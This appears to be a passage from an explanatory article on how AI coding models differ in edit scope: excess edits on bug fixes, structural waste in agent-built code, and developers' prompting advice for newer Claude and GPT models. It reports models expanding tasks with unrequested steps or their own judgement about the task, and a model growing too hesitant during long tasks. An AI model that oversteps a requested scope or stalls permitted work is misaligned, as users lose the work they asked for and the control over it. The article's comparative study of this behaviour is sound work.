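Anthropic's warning can be accurate even though Claude Opus 4.6 made the smallest repairs of all the settings tested in the bug-fix results. A model repairing one short function in a single reply can't create extra files and has little reason to design for the future, but an agent building a feature can do both. SlopCodeBench, which gives agents that kind of work, found much more structural waste in Opus 4.6's code than in human projects. A low excess edit distance on bug fixes therefore doesn't mean that an agent will keep a larger project simple.

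Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (April 2026) describes Opus 4.7 as better than Opus 4.6 at handling ambiguity and able to work through unclear tasks with less direction. This could make it better at inferring the limits of a request, but it could also make it more likely to act on its own guess about what the user meant. The description alone doesn't show which happened.

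Anthropic's general guide lists "literal instruction following" as a topic in the pages for two later models, *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* and *Prompting Claude Sonnet 5*. For Sonnet 5, it is one of the listed differences from Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Prompting Claude Opus 5* gives an example of literal obedience. If a user asks for a code review that reports only serious problems, the model may leave out real but less serious bugs. Anthropic suggests asking the model to report everything and filtering the list in a separate step.

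A literal model should be less likely to break a stated limit, but it could still miss an unstated one.

An old problem can also return in a newer model. Anthropic warns that Opus 5 can expand a task by adding steps the user didn't request or by applying its own judgement about what the task should be. For narrow tasks, the company recommends instructing the model to deliver what the user asked for at the intended scope, and to mention any better approach in a sentence before carrying on with the original task. The instruction also covers finishing the whole job, presumably because a warning only against doing too much could make the model stop early.

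Some excess work comes from instructions that users wrote for older models. Opus 5 checks its own work without being told to, so asking it for a final verification step makes it check too much. Anthropic says that removing such requests saves tokens without lowering quality. It also says that Opus 5 often writes longer reports and other documents than earlier models did. In its safety evaluations, Anthropic describes the model's replies in longer conversations as too long and too detailed. Those evaluations cover harmful requests and user wellbeing, so they don't show that its code is longer too.

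Anthropic still treats scope as something to adjust for each model, including Claude Sonnet 5.5. It has since added Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 to its general guide, where the topics for those models include approvals, code ownership and "caution that builds up". The last topic suggests that a model can also have the opposite problem and become too hesitant during a long task.

OpenAI's advice on GPT-5.5 is less direct. OpenAI recommends telling coding agents explicitly what to reuse, which tests are expected, what counts as finished, and when to continue or ask for help, but it doesn't say that GPT-5.5 tends to overstep. The advice is still worth following, because the model made large repairs by default in the bug-fix test, and the preservation instruction nearly halved their excess.

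### Why is it hard to say what causes the differences?

A comparison between two releases rarely isolates one cause, because the developer may have changed the training data, rewards, model size and harness at the same time. Claude Sonnet's improvement on bug fixes, for example, could come from training that favoured small edits, better bug-finding, or both. Another developer therefore can't tell from the results what to copy, although a user can see which release made smaller repairs on this test.

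Size comparisons between closed models are weaker still, because their developers usually don't publish parameter counts. Price and product names are only rough substitutes. Even with open models, it can be unclear which should count as larger. Qwen3 235B, for example, uses only about 22 billion of its parameters for each token, fewer than a conventional 32B model uses.

Families such as Qwen2.5-Coder are better for studying size because one developer released versions of many sizes together. Even within a family, a small difference in excess edit distance means little unless every model attempts the same bugs, several times each.

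Comparing the same model with reasoning on and off avoids most of these problems, but the amount of reasoning still differs between models. Zhu and colleagues, for example, limited Claude models to 10,000 thinking tokens and set other models to their highest available effort. This comparison is also becoming harder to run because thinking is always on in Claude Opus 5.5 and the Claude Fable 5 models. Researchers can compare effort levels on these models but can't turn reasoning off.
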